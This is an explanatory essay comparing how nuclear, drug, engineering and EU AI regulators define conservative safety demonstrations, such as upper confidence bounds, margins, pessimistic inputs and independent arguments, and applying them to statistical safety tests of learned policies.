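Regulators have always had to decide despite doubts that a confidence level doesn't cover, such as that the model may be wrong or a hazard may be missing from the analysis. They usually ask for a "conservative" case. In practice, "conservative" can mean four different things, which protect against different errors.

### Four kinds of conservatism

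In the Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), British nuclear operators define an analysis as conservative if its models, data and assumptions should put the result on the safe side of the best estimate. For example, an analyst whose best estimate of a worker's radiation dose in an accident is 15 millisieverts (mSv) might report 60 mSv. The guide adds that people use "best estimate" for the mean, the median or the most common value, and recommends the mean.

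The table applies each kind of conservatism to the policy with four harms in 1,000 episodes and a 1% ceiling:

| Kind | Applied to the policy | Protects against | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic inputs | Assume that 30% of patients are children, not 10% | Doubt about a particular assumption | Several such inputs can give an absurd result |
| Margin below the limit | Require an estimated risk of at most 0.5% | Errors that nobody can quantify | A fixed margin ignores the amount of data |
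| Upper confidence bound | Require the 95% bound to be at most 1% | Sampling error | Depends on the test's assumptions |
| Independent lines of evidence | Add a fixed maximum dose and a low blood sugar alarm | A mistake in any one argument | The arguments may share a hidden flaw |

The policy has an estimated risk of 0.4% and passes under any one of the first three. But it fails if the regulator combines the larger share of children with the upper bound, because the bound then rises to about 1.5%.

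A margin can't replace a confidence bound either. A policy with one harm in 250 episodes also has an estimated risk of 0.4%, which satisfies the 0.5% margin, but its upper confidence bound is 1.9%.

### How pessimistic inputs multiply

To estimate the dose from an airborne release, an analyst multiplies several uncertain quantities, including how much radioactive material is present, what fraction escapes and how much the filters remove. If the analyst makes each of these three inputs ten times worse than its best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate. The Safety Case Forum warns that analysts often don't notice this compounding.

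The result is also far more cautious than any single input. Suppose each of the three inputs has a 5% chance of being worse than its pessimistic value, and the inputs are independent and lognormal (a skewed distribution common in risk analysis). The true dose then has only about a 0.2% chance of exceeding the calculated one. For 95% confidence in the dose, an analyst would need to multiply the central estimate by about 54, not 1,000. The guide cites a rule of thumb that using mean values for nearly all the inputs and high values for one or two gives a result close to the 95th percentile, which avoids most of the excess caution.

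"Conservative" can mean different numbers even for a single input. In the guide's example of 10,000 consignments of waste, the mean radioactivity was 0.3 gigabecquerels, the 90th percentile was 2.0, the 99th was 3.4 and the highest was 29. Companies have used both percentiles. One operator routinely calculated a worst case and a best estimate for internal radiation doses, and the two differed by a factor of about 200. Its staff reviewed the best estimate and found it was already conservative enough.

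Excessive caution can also create new hazards. In one plant, the designers gave a tank of hot radioactive liquid four cooling coils, which cooled it too much, so the operators shut down two. Nobody considered at first that an unused coil might leak, fill with radioactive liquid and carry it outside the shielding when restarted. Reviewers later noticed the danger and withdrew the restart instruction before anyone was exposed.

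The guide gives fewer examples of too little caution because it treats this as less common. In one example, an analyst knew that a facility had had two fires within ten years but assumed a rate of one fire in 10,000 years, arguing that new precautions would prevent any more.

### Best estimates and pessimistic tests in Britain

In the 2026 draft of its safety assessment principles, ONR asks nuclear operators to identify uncertainties and apply enough conservatism "to give the required level of confidence in the safety claims". The draft doesn't set a percentage for that confidence, and inspectors judge how much conservatism is enough. ONR expects more rigour where the risk is higher or less well understood.

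In the same draft, ONR tells operators to compare their risk with the tolerability limits on a "realistic or best estimate basis", because the limits came from actual industrial data. Suppose a mine's accident records show a yearly risk of death of 1 in 5,000, and a nuclear plant has the same true risk. If the plant's analysts use inputs that overstate the risk sixfold, the plant will appear to exceed the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers, while the mine will not.

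These two instructions are compatible because they apply to different analyses:

| Analysis | What it examines | Basis ONR expects |
|---|---|---|
| Design-basis analysis | Whether safety measures cope with foreseeable faults | Appropriately conservative |
| Probabilistic safety analysis | The plant's overall risk and its main causes | Best estimate as far as possible |
| Severe accident analysis | What else could prevent or limit a disaster | Best estimate, with conservative design where uncertainty is large |

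In a design-basis analysis, the operator starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and adds further difficulties. The analysis assumes the worst single failure in the safety measures, the worst combination of equipment that the rules allow to be out of service, and the most difficult permitted starting conditions. The operator then calculates the dose and compares it with a limit that depends on how often the initial fault occurs:

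| Frequency of the initial fault | Highest dose to someone off the site |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000 years | 1 mSv |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 years | 10 mSv |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 years | 100 mSv |

The operator must also show that a small change in the assumptions doesn't cause a disproportionately large increase in harm (a "cliff edge"). ONR accepts less conservatism for rarer faults and combinations of faults, and a best estimate for the rarest.

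An equivalent test for an insulin policy might combine a faulty glucose sensor, a missed meal and unusually heavy exercise, and require that the patient still avoid severe low blood sugar. It would check whether the safeguards work in one bad situation chosen in advance. A test of true risk instead averages over all situations, weighted by how often they occur, so a policy could pass either test and fail the other.

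One of ONR's requirements comes close to a ceiling paired with a confidence level. The operator must show that any accident that could cause a large or early release of radiation is either physically impossible or "extremely unlikely, with a high degree of confidence". ONR gives no number for the confidence. It expects evidence from both probability calculations and engineering analysis.

### Several independent arguments

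ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains how inspectors deal with uncertainty in general. They expect a "multi-faceted safety case" built on independent and diverse arguments, so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. They also expect conservative data and assumptions, as well as safety factors.

If there is a 10% chance that a test's assumptions are wrong, more testing can't reduce the doubt this creates about safety, but a separate argument can. That argument, such as a physical limit on the dose, might also have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the two errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If both depend on the same faulty model of the patient, that chance could be as high as 10%. The benefit therefore depends on how independent the arguments are, which is hard to measure.

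ONR also warns against using pessimistic analysis to look for improvements. In severe accidents, overly conservative assumptions can lead an operator to conclude wrongly that nothing more is worth doing. If analysts assume that a reactor building always fails in such an accident, a new system for cooling the building will appear to save nobody. But the system may be well worth its cost if a realistic analysis shows that the cooled building would survive half the time. ONR also recommends best estimates when an operator has to balance short-term and long-term risks, as in decommissioning. The Safety Case Forum describes how an exaggerated accident risk can lead to extra inspections that expose inspectors to more radiation than the inspections are likely to prevent.

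A best-estimate calculation uses the most realistic assumptions, so it can miss a nearby "cliff edge", where a small change in conditions makes the consequences much worse. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore expects operators to repeat the calculation with different assumptions.

A regulator can also keep the risk estimate realistic and apply caution to the decision instead. By law, a British operator can reject a safety improvement only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. No fixed formula defines gross disproportion, but for high risks ONR starts from a factor of 10, which came from evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry. On that basis, an improvement with an expected benefit of £1 million could be required even if it cost several million.

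### The status of the British draft

The principles are still a draft, which ONR (2026) published for consultation on 27 July 2026, with comments accepted until 18 September. ONR aims to publish the final version in December 2026 (*Safety assessment principles consultation 2026*, 2026). The basic approach is older than the draft. In the previous edition, as quoted by the Safety Case Forum, ONR asked for "appropriate conservatism but without undue pessimism".

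The tolerability framework is also under review. A government taskforce criticised the nuclear sector's "overly conservative, process-driven culture", as NEI Magazine reported, and recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define which risks are tolerable. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the government promised an independent expert panel on the framework. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* gives June 2026 as the panel's deadline. But Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* at the end of September that clarifications on risk definitions were more than 90 days late. ONR plans to update its risk framework once it has the panel's findings.

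The draft already raises some of the levels below which inspectors stop asking for improvements. The level for the normal yearly dose to a person off the site rises from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv. The draft does not change the upper limits on the risk of death.

### Mean risk in US nuclear regulation

The NRC also compares overall risk with its guidelines without using an upper confidence bound. The NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* covers requests to change the approved design or operation of a nuclear plant. One of its measures is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that would seriously damage the reactor's fuel:

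| Increase in core damage frequency per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, usually without a calculation of total risk |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Doesn't normally consider it |

The NRC compares these figures with mean values. Analysts describe their uncertainty about each input, such as a pump's failure rate, as a probability distribution. They then combine these distributions into one for the plant's core damage frequency and take its mean.

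Suppose the analysts' median for this frequency is 1 in 50,000 a year, and they see a 5% chance that the frequency is above 1 in 5,000. If the distribution is lognormal, the mean is about 1 in 19,000. The plant therefore meets the guideline of 1 in 10,000, although the 95% upper bound is twice the guideline. The mean is more cautious than the median because it gives weight to very high frequencies, but it is well below the upper bound.

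Multiplying average values can understate the mean risk. Suppose an accident happens only if two identical valves fail, and each valve's mean failure probability is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the means gives 1 in a million. But because the valves are identical, analysts who underestimate the failure probability of one also underestimate it for the other. With as much uncertainty as in the previous example, the correct mean is about 7 in a million. The NRC asks licensees to account for this effect unless they can show that it is unimportant.

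The decision also depends on more than this comparison. The NRC calls the boundaries between its regions "intentionally blurry" and wants more detailed analysis as a result gets closer to one. The licensee must separately show that the change keeps sufficient safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that don't all depend on the same equipment. If the risk analysis leaves out a hazard, the licensee can extend the analysis, accept a stricter guideline or argue that the omission doesn't matter. The NRC can use a mean for the overall risk because these other requirements deal with much of the remaining uncertainty.

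### Reactor cooling and the 59-run rule

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a confidence level for emergency cooling. If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its coolant, the emergency system must keep the metal cladding around the fuel below 1,204°C (2,200°F), among other limits. The NRC originally required analysts to use specified pessimistic inputs, such as 20% more heat from radioactive decay than the standard of the time predicted. In 1988 it also began accepting realistic calculations if they showed a "high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within the limits. Its 1989 guidance accepted 95% as high enough.

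Analysts commonly show this by running a computer model of the accident many times. Each run uses a different random set of values for the uncertain inputs, such as the initial power and the rate of heat transfer. If the temperature limit were just low enough that only 95% of possible runs stayed below it, the chance that 59 independent runs would all do so would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If fewer than 95% of all possible runs would stay below the temperature limit, the chance that 59 randomly chosen runs all do is under 5%. So if all 59 stay below the limit, the analysts can state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all possible runs would. With 58 runs the chance could reach 5.1%, which is slightly too high. The calculation comes from a 1941 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks and works for any distribution of temperatures.

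The criterion has three numbers because it answers three questions:

- The 1,204°C limit defines an unacceptable outcome.
- The 95% probability sets the share of possible outcomes that must be acceptable.
- The 95% confidence allows for having only 59 runs.

A Seldonian test with harm scored as 1 or 0 has the same structure. Suppose an episode counts as harmful when the temperature exceeds 1,204°C, the risk ceiling is 5%, and δ is 5%. The policy then passes if all of 59 test episodes are harmless. Users of a learned policy often overlook the temperature limit because it appears only in the definition of harm.

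The 5% ceiling applies only after a large pipe has broken, which is extremely rare, and exceeding the temperature limit doesn't necessarily release radiation. It would otherwise be very high for an accident that damages a reactor. The runs also sample from the analysts' model rather than from real accidents, so 59 successful runs wouldn't reveal whether the model omits something important about how steam moves through the core.

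With so few runs, the test often rejects designs that are good enough. If only 1% of possible runs exceed the limit, there is still a 45% chance that at least one of the 59 will. Analysts can instead plan 93 runs and ignore the highest temperature, or 124 runs and ignore the highest two. They have to choose the number of runs in advance, for the same reason that a designer can't extend a failed safety test.

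The cladding must also not oxidise too much or produce too much hydrogen. If the analysts count a run as a failure when it breaks any of the three limits, 59 runs without a failure are still enough. They need 124 runs if they want a separate upper bound for each quantity, with 95% confidence that all three hold.

### A confidence level for nuclear waste

US rules for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico, combine a risk ceiling with a required confidence level. CustomsMobile's *Containment requirements*, a reprint of the federal rule, gives two ceilings on the total release of radioactive material over 10,000 years. The chance of exceeding a set amount must be below 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times that amount must be below 1 in 1,000.

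Nobody can test a repository for 10,000 years, so the operator uses a computer model. Each set of randomly chosen inputs, such as the properties of the surrounding rock, produces a curve showing the chance that the release will exceed each possible amount. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the operator must show with at least 95% statistical confidence that the mean of these curves meets the ceilings. eCFR's *Results of compliance assessments* sets a similar requirement for radiation doses and contamination of drinking water sources, but there both the mean and the median must comply.

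The operator must also run the model enough times to have a 95% chance that the highest result exceeds the 99th percentile. This takes 299 runs, which is also the number of harmless episodes needed for a 1% risk ceiling at 95% confidence. In its review of one assessment, the EPA (2010) reported that 300 were needed. Each of the 300 curves was based on 10,000 simulated futures.

This 95% is a weaker guarantee than the confidence level in a Seldonian test. It accounts for the sampling error from drawing only 300 sets of inputs, which the operator can make as small as desired by running the model more times. More runs add no information about the rock. Uncertainty about the rock is represented by the spread of the curves, but the ceilings apply to their mean, so some individual curves can exceed the ceilings. The rule is therefore closer to the NRC's use of mean risk than it first appears.

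### Heart risk and diabetes drugs

US drug regulation provides a clearer example of an upper confidence bound that determined approval. In 2007, a combined analysis of earlier trials linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks. In December 2008, the FDA issued guidance that required developers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes to limit this risk. They had to compare the rate of major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, between patients on the new drug and patients in a control group. The FDA then looked at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates:

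| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Above 1.8 | The developer needed a further large safety trial before approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA could approve the drug, but generally required a trial afterwards to show that the figure was below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The developer generally didn't need a further trial |

This relative ceiling has a confidence level and becomes stricter after approval. Because the interval is two-sided, its upper end allows an error rate of 2.5%.

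The stricter ceiling requires far more evidence. If a drug has no effect on cardiovascular risk, and its developer wants a 90% chance of passing, the number of cardiovascular events needed in a trial with two equal groups is about

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln r)²

where r is the ceiling. This gives about 122 events for a ceiling of 1.8 and 611 for 1.3. Splitting the requirement let patients use a new drug after the smaller amount of evidence, at the cost of more uncertainty during the first years of use. A drug could pass the first test with an estimated ratio of 1.26, which would mean 26% more events than in the control group.

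The guidance led to a series of very large trials, including these three:

| Trial | Drug | Patients | Estimated ratio | Upper end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR-TIMI 53 | Saxagliptin | 16,492 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| EMPA-REG OUTCOME | Empagliflozin | 7,020 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| LEADER | Liraglutide | 9,340 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

All three drugs met the 1.3 ceiling. Empagliflozin and liraglutide also reduced cardiovascular events, a benefit doctors might not have discovered without the safety requirement. The saxagliptin trial found 27% more hospital admissions for heart failure, but the drug still met the ceiling because the main safety measure didn't count these admissions. The researchers noticed this harm only because they had recorded heart failure separately.

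In 2018, the FDA's advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement for cardiovascular trials. The FDA still replaced the guidance with a new draft in March 2020, because the completed trials had not shown an increased risk of heart attacks and similar events. The draft dropped the two ceilings and instead recommended at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug in late-stage trials, with minimum numbers of older patients and of patients with heart or kidney disease.

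That change reduced certainty considerably. If two patients in every 100 have a cardiovascular event each year, and the control group is equally large, trials of this size will record about 160 events. This is enough for the 1.8 ceiling but only about a quarter of what the 1.3 ceiling needs. Companies may have abandoned riskier drugs because they expected them to fail, so the good record of the tested drugs doesn't prove that the old rule was unnecessary. But the new approach covers a wider range of patients and harms, which a single ratio can miss.

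### Failure rates in engineering standards

Two widely used engineering standards set confidence levels for equipment failure rates, often below 95%. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems, requires at least 70% confidence in component failure rates. Route 2H, one of its two routes for showing that hardware is reliable enough, relies on records from actual use. Under that route, engineers must improve the system until they are more than 90% confident that it meets its overall failure target.

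ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, also uses 70% when a manufacturer argues that a part has already proved itself in use. At the strictest safety level, the rate of potentially dangerous incidents must be below one per billion hours. With no incidents, the required experience is

ln(1/0.3) × 1 billion hours ≈ 1.2 billion hours

At 95% confidence it would be 3 billion hours. Manufacturers can reach that figure only by adding up the hours from millions of cars, and those hours count only if the cars used essentially the same part in similar conditions.

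Requiring 70% confidence would make the test in the running example much easier to pass. With a 1% ceiling, a policy could pass with seven harms in 1,000 episodes instead of four, or with 120 harmless episodes instead of 299. A policy just over the ceiling would pass in up to 30% of tests.

This level is more defensible for components, because a system's failure rate is the sum of many components' rates. Suppose a system has ten components, and each failed five times in equally long tests. If engineers add up the ten upper bounds at 70% confidence, the total is an upper bound for the whole system with about 99% confidence, because the estimates are unlikely to be too low for all ten. The same kind of bound from a single test of a learned policy has only 70% confidence.

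The failure rates in these standards cover random hardware faults, such as a worn-out relay. For design mistakes, including most software faults, both standards rely mainly on requirements for how engineers specify, build, review and test the system. A flaw in a learned policy is closer to a design mistake, because every copy of the policy will do the same harmful thing in the same situation.

### European rules for AI

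The European Union's rules for AI use similar language but leave the numbers to the companies. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter for the most capable models. Companies that sign it define levels of risk in advance, mostly in terms of what a model is able to do, and decide which levels are acceptable. They must include a "safety margin" that allows for three sources of uncertainty:

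- The model's abilities may improve after the assessment.
- The assessment may have missed abilities that the model already has.
- Users or attackers may get around the safeguards.

This is a margin below the limit, not an upper confidence bound. Suppose a company decides a model is too dangerous to release if it can complete 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks. It might set its cutoff at 35% because better prompting or tools could raise the score later. A confidence bound would account only for the uncertainty from testing a limited number of tasks. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin or how to calculate it, so two companies could choose very different margins for the same result.

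The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

Article 9 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or medical care. Providers must test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. These obligations were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them so that they would apply by December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A main reason was the delay in writing the technical standards that would fill in the details.

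A probabilistic threshold could be a risk ceiling, but Article 9 doesn't specify how certain a provider must be that the system meets it. An estimate below the threshold could therefore be enough, even if it is based on very few episodes. The Article does require the provider to set the threshold before testing, so the provider can't choose a more lenient one after seeing the result.

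## Whether a ceiling with a confidence level meets that expectation

A developer could submit a passed safety test as the conservative demonstration that a regulator expects. The case for accepting it has five premises:

1. The algorithm bounds the same quantity that the regulator limits.
2. The regulator wants an upper bound on that quantity, not a best estimate, to be under the limit.
3. Sampling error is the uncertainty that matters.
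4. One fixed value of δ expresses how much caution the regulator requires.
5. A policy that passes the test needs no further evidence of safety.

The American rule on heart risk from diabetes drugs came close to satisfying the first four. Elsewhere, each premise holds only under certain conditions.

### Does the algorithm bound what the regulator limits?

Regulators usually limit a person's risk per year, while the algorithm limits the risk per episode. Suppose the limit is the British one for members of the public, 1 death in 10,000 a year, and a person goes through 1,000 episodes a year. The ceiling is then

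(1 / 10,000) / 1,000 = 1 in 10 million per episode

At 95% confidence, this takes about 30 million harmless test episodes, or 30,000 person-years of use. Testing an insulin policy with one episode a day takes the same number of person-years, because that number doesn't depend on how many episodes there are in a year.

Even this ceiling is too high, because the yearly limit covers every hazard a person is exposed to. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, point out that companies must therefore scale the limit down before applying it to a single source of risk. If the policy may use a tenth of the limit, the ceiling falls to 1 in 100 million and the number of test episodes rises to 300 million.

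An average can also hide a minority at much higher risk. ONR normally applies individual limits to a hypothetical person among the most exposed. Suppose a policy's average risk of death is 1 in 10 million per episode, but 2% of its users account for half of the deaths. At 1,000 episodes a year, each of those users has a yearly risk of 1 in 400, which is 25 times the limit.

A limit on individual risk also doesn't control how many people die at once. If a million people each have a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, about 100 will die each year. They could die one at a time or all on the day of a faulty update. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is one in 5,000 years. To show by testing alone that a policy met a similar limit, a developer would need to operate the entire fleet for about 15,000 years without such an accident.

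The best reply is that the user can define g, the measure of undesirable behaviour, as the risk to the most exposed group, set the ceiling at only a share of the yearly limit, and add a second constraint for accidents with many victims. These choices make the premise true, but they also require a larger test, because the episodes must come from that group or involve that kind of accident. Such a test is feasible for mild and common harms, but nobody could complete it for deaths.

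### Does the regulator want an upper bound?

The drug rule required an upper bound. British and American nuclear regulators, by contrast, compare overall risk with their limits using best estimates or means. If a developer applies an upper bound to a limit that was meant for best estimates, the result is a second layer of caution. With 1,000 test episodes and a 1% ceiling, it makes a large difference:

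| True risk | Chance that the estimate is at most 1% | Chance that the 95% bound is at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 44% |
| Just over 1% | 58% | 2.9% |
| 1.5% | 12% | Below 0.1% |

A regulator could reasonably object that the bound rejects more than half of the policies whose risk is half the permitted level. It also puts a new policy at a disadvantage to an older system that only needed a best estimate of risk within the limit.

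But the middle row shows that, without the bound, a policy just over the ceiling passes more often than not. Nuclear regulators can accept a best estimate because they separately require safety margins, several layers of protection and a pessimistic analysis of individual faults. A learned policy may have none of these, in which case the bound is the only layer of caution.

Extra layers of caution become a fault when they accumulate unnoticed. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated cancer risks. The EPA fitted a curve to results from high doses and used the steepest slope at low doses that the data could not rule out at 95% confidence. This usually doubled or tripled the estimated risk, and occasionally raised it by several orders of magnitude. The EPA had often already assumed that factories ran at full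 capacity, that people spent their whole lives outdoors at the most polluted spot, and that humans were as sensitive as the most sensitive animals tested.

Jamali (2015) finds in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses* that attempts at reasonable conservatism quickly become extreme when analysts lack a method that accounts explicitly for uncertainty, and that even experts underestimate how quickly this happens. A single confidence bound on the final figure accounts explicitly for sampling error. It adds a known amount of caution, which shrinks as data accumulate. The second layer is therefore defensible if the developer also reports the best estimate and doesn't make every input pessimistic.

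### Is sampling error the uncertainty that matters?

This premise requires the test conditions, the measure of harm and the records to be right or nearly right, because δ doesn't cover errors in them. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how safety assessments can be badly wrong even after a thorough and costly process. A claim might fail because of a wrong assumption, a hazard missing from the analysis or a mistake in the argument.

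They illustrate the effect with an assessor who is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion demands, and certain that, even if that claim is wrong, it fails at most once in 1,000. The worst-case expected risk is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so strengthening the claim to one in a trillion would barely reduce the risk.

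Sampling error can still be the main problem when a test is small and closely resembles real use. One harm in 250 episodes gives an estimated risk of 0.4% and an upper bound of 1.9%, almost five times as high. A different mix of patients that raised the true risk by half would matter much less than this sampling error. With 400 harms in 100,000 episodes, the estimate is the same but the bound is only 0.43%, so the mix of patients would matter more. The premise that sampling error is the main problem therefore becomes less true as the developer collects more data.

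A ceiling with a confidence level fails altogether when somebody is trying to cause the harm. ONR doesn't use its numerical risk framework for security, because the deliberate acts of an "intelligent adversary" aren't suited to that kind of estimate. The same applies to a language model whose users search for prompts that produce dangerous answers. A random sample of ordinary prompts, however large, gives little information about the prompts those users will find.

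Somebody has to make a judgement about doubts that test data can't settle. Bishop and colleagues concluded in their 2011 work on conservative claims that expert judgement would inevitably keep an important role for this reason.

### Who should choose δ?

Thomas and colleagues leave δ to the user of the algorithm. In a regulated industry that is often the developer, who gains from releasing the policy. The choice has consequences for other people. With 1,000 test episodes and a 1% ceiling, the options include:

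| δ | Harms allowed | Chance that a policy just over 1% passes | Chance that a policy at 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 22% | 87% |
| 5% | 4 | 2.9% | 44% |
| 1% | 2 | 0.3% | 12% |

A statistician can calculate this table but can't decide which row is best, because that depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous policy than to withhold a safe one. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that scientists should estimate risks and policy makers should decide what to do about them. They object to technical conventions that conceal choices about values, and a default confidence level of 95% can easily become such a convention. The regulator should therefore set δ, or at least its highest permitted value, before the test.

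A single confidence level for every harm would be hard to justify. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, observe that people seem to expect stricter safety levels to come with higher confidence. The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 was not very consistent on this point. According to their paper, the standard required 70% confidence for hardware failure rates, gave examples of 95% and 99% for operating experience, and in one table treated 95% as low effectiveness and 99.9% as high.

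The severity of a harm should mainly affect the ceiling or the cost score, rather than δ. Suppose a harm is 100 times worse than a mild one for which a 1% ceiling and a δ of 5% made sense. Lowering the ceiling to 0.01% raises the number of harmless test episodes needed from 299 to about 30,000. Lowering δ to 0.05% raises it only to 757, but the policy may then still cause the severe harm in one episode out of 100. Nichols and Zeckhauser similarly argue that if people dread cancer more than other causes of death, the government should give cancer deaths more weight without changing its estimate of their probability.

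A better reason to vary δ is that some mistaken releases do more damage than others. If a hospital tries a policy on 100 patients for a month and checks them every day, it can withdraw a bad policy quickly, so a δ of 20% might be acceptable. If a manufacturer sends the same policy to a million patients, 0.1% would be more appropriate. At a 1% ceiling, a δ of 20% requires 161 harmless episodes and a δ of 0.1% requires 688, so the stricter level is feasible in many cases.

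### As confident as reasonably practicable

British law requires operators to make risk as low as reasonably practicable. In a report published through the Health and Safety Executive in 1998, a study group on computers in the nuclear industry recommended that operators also be as confident as reasonably practicable that their claims about risk are true. Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom took part in the study, noted in 2007 that nobody had yet adopted this principle.

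They defend the principle by showing that more confidence can lower the expected risk even if the system stays the same. Beliefs about a small failure probability are usually lopsided, since the true figure can't be below zero but could be far above the most likely value. Evidence that rules out the high values therefore lowers the expected value. In their example, the most likely value is 0.003 per demand. An assessor who is fairly certain of this has an expected value of 0.004, while a much more doubtful assessor, who is only 67% confident that the figure is below 0.01, has an expected value of 0.01.

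They also asked 12 experts to judge a safety system from a published case study. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that the failure probability was below 0.01, but their beliefs implied an average failure probability of about 0.01. With only 12 people and one system, the experiment mainly shows that lopsided beliefs are plausible.

For a learned policy, the principle would require more testing until the effort was grossly disproportionate to the doubt it removed. With a 1% ceiling and no harms in testing, raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes 160 more episodes, and raising it to 99.9% takes another 229. A developer has no good excuse for stopping at 95% if each episode is a few seconds of reliable simulation, but there may be a strong case for stopping if each one is a day in a patient's life.

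The principle has two weaknesses as a replacement for a fixed δ. It sets no minimum confidence level, so a developer with expensive tests could claim that 60% confidence was all that was practicable. It also encourages developers to keep testing until they are confident enough, which invalidates an ordinary confidence bound. In a workable version, the regulator would set a maximum δ, and developers would have to achieve a lower δ where that costs little. They would also use either a sample size fixed in advance or an anytime-valid test.

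ONR already asks for something similar. In its 2024 guidance, it tells operators to consider reducing uncertainty through research or better data where reasonably practicable, but it doesn't specify a level of confidence.

### Doubts about putting a number on confidence

Some safety engineers distrust numerical confidence in general. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve techniques that calculate confidence in a safety claim from judgements about the evidence, and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results.

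One example system had 21 hazards, with separate evidence for each. When all the evidence was good, one technique gave the overall safety claim a score of 0.80. When the evidence for one hazard was almost certainly inadequate, the score fell only to 0.77, still high enough for the argument to count as acceptable. Graydon and Holloway then described 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score dropped to 0.08. With another technique, reducing confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%.

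These results don't discredit the δ of a safety test, which comes from the probability of a test result rather than an expert's score. Anyone can check δ by running the algorithm on thousands of simulated data sets. The criticism applies when an assessor combines δ with personal judgements, such as 90% confidence that the test conditions match real use. The combined figure looks as precise as δ but is much harder to check.

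Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, think such figures can still be useful, particularly for deciding how much evidence to demand at different levels of risk. They acknowledge that numbers can mislead. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, managers relied on quantitative estimates while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. But words can also mislead, as when people interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

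Their earlier method multiplied the confidence in each supporting claim, or added up the doubts, so ten claims at 95% each would give only 60% or 50% confidence in the conclusion, respectively. They no longer recommend this for general use, because it treats claims about different hazards the same way as several arguments for one conclusion. Their new method distinguishes these cases, and they show that it avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. This improvement is necessary, but it doesn't establish that the figures are accurate. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different analysts reach similar results and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents.

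### Is passing the test enough?

Passing the test isn't enough under British law. ONR explains that no legal duty requires a risk to be "tolerable". Apart from some legal limits on radiation doses, its numerical targets are guidance for inspectors. The duty is to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, and ONR expects operators to start from recognised good practice in engineering and operation. If an insulin policy passed with a true risk of 0.9%, and a cheap alarm would halve that risk, the manufacturer would still have to add the alarm.

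Passing the test also doesn't show why the harms in it occurred. In the running example, the policy passes with four harms in 1,000 episodes, and the algorithm releases it without anyone investigating them. According to Graydon and Holloway, the accepted practice in safety engineering is to investigate the cause of any undesired test result before deciding to overlook it. If all four patients had exercised heavily that afternoon, the manufacturer could correct the fault or warn users. It would also be useful to learn that they had nothing in common.

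In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess a safety case in four ways: whether its logic is sound, how probable its claims are, whether it withstands deliberate attempts to refute it, and what risks remain. They want confidence to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. A safety test mainly helps show how probable the claims are, and a single report of patients whose glucose sensors behave differently from those in the test could overturn its result.

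The best argument for relying on the test alone is that an engineer's convincing explanation of why a policy is safe can be wrong, while a test on real patients measures the outcome without depending on any explanation. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials support them, even though nobody fully understands how they work. The argument is strong for harms that are mild, frequent and quick to appear, because the test is large enough to detect them.

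For rare and severe harms, the test is too small to replace understanding, so independent arguments are necessary. It is hard to say how much they add, and Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright call the relationship between extra arguments and confidence "subtle". A limit on the maximum dose that works separately from the policy can rule out some of the worst outcomes, which a second test on the same simulator can't do because it would repeat any error in the simulator.

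### The dispute over conservatism

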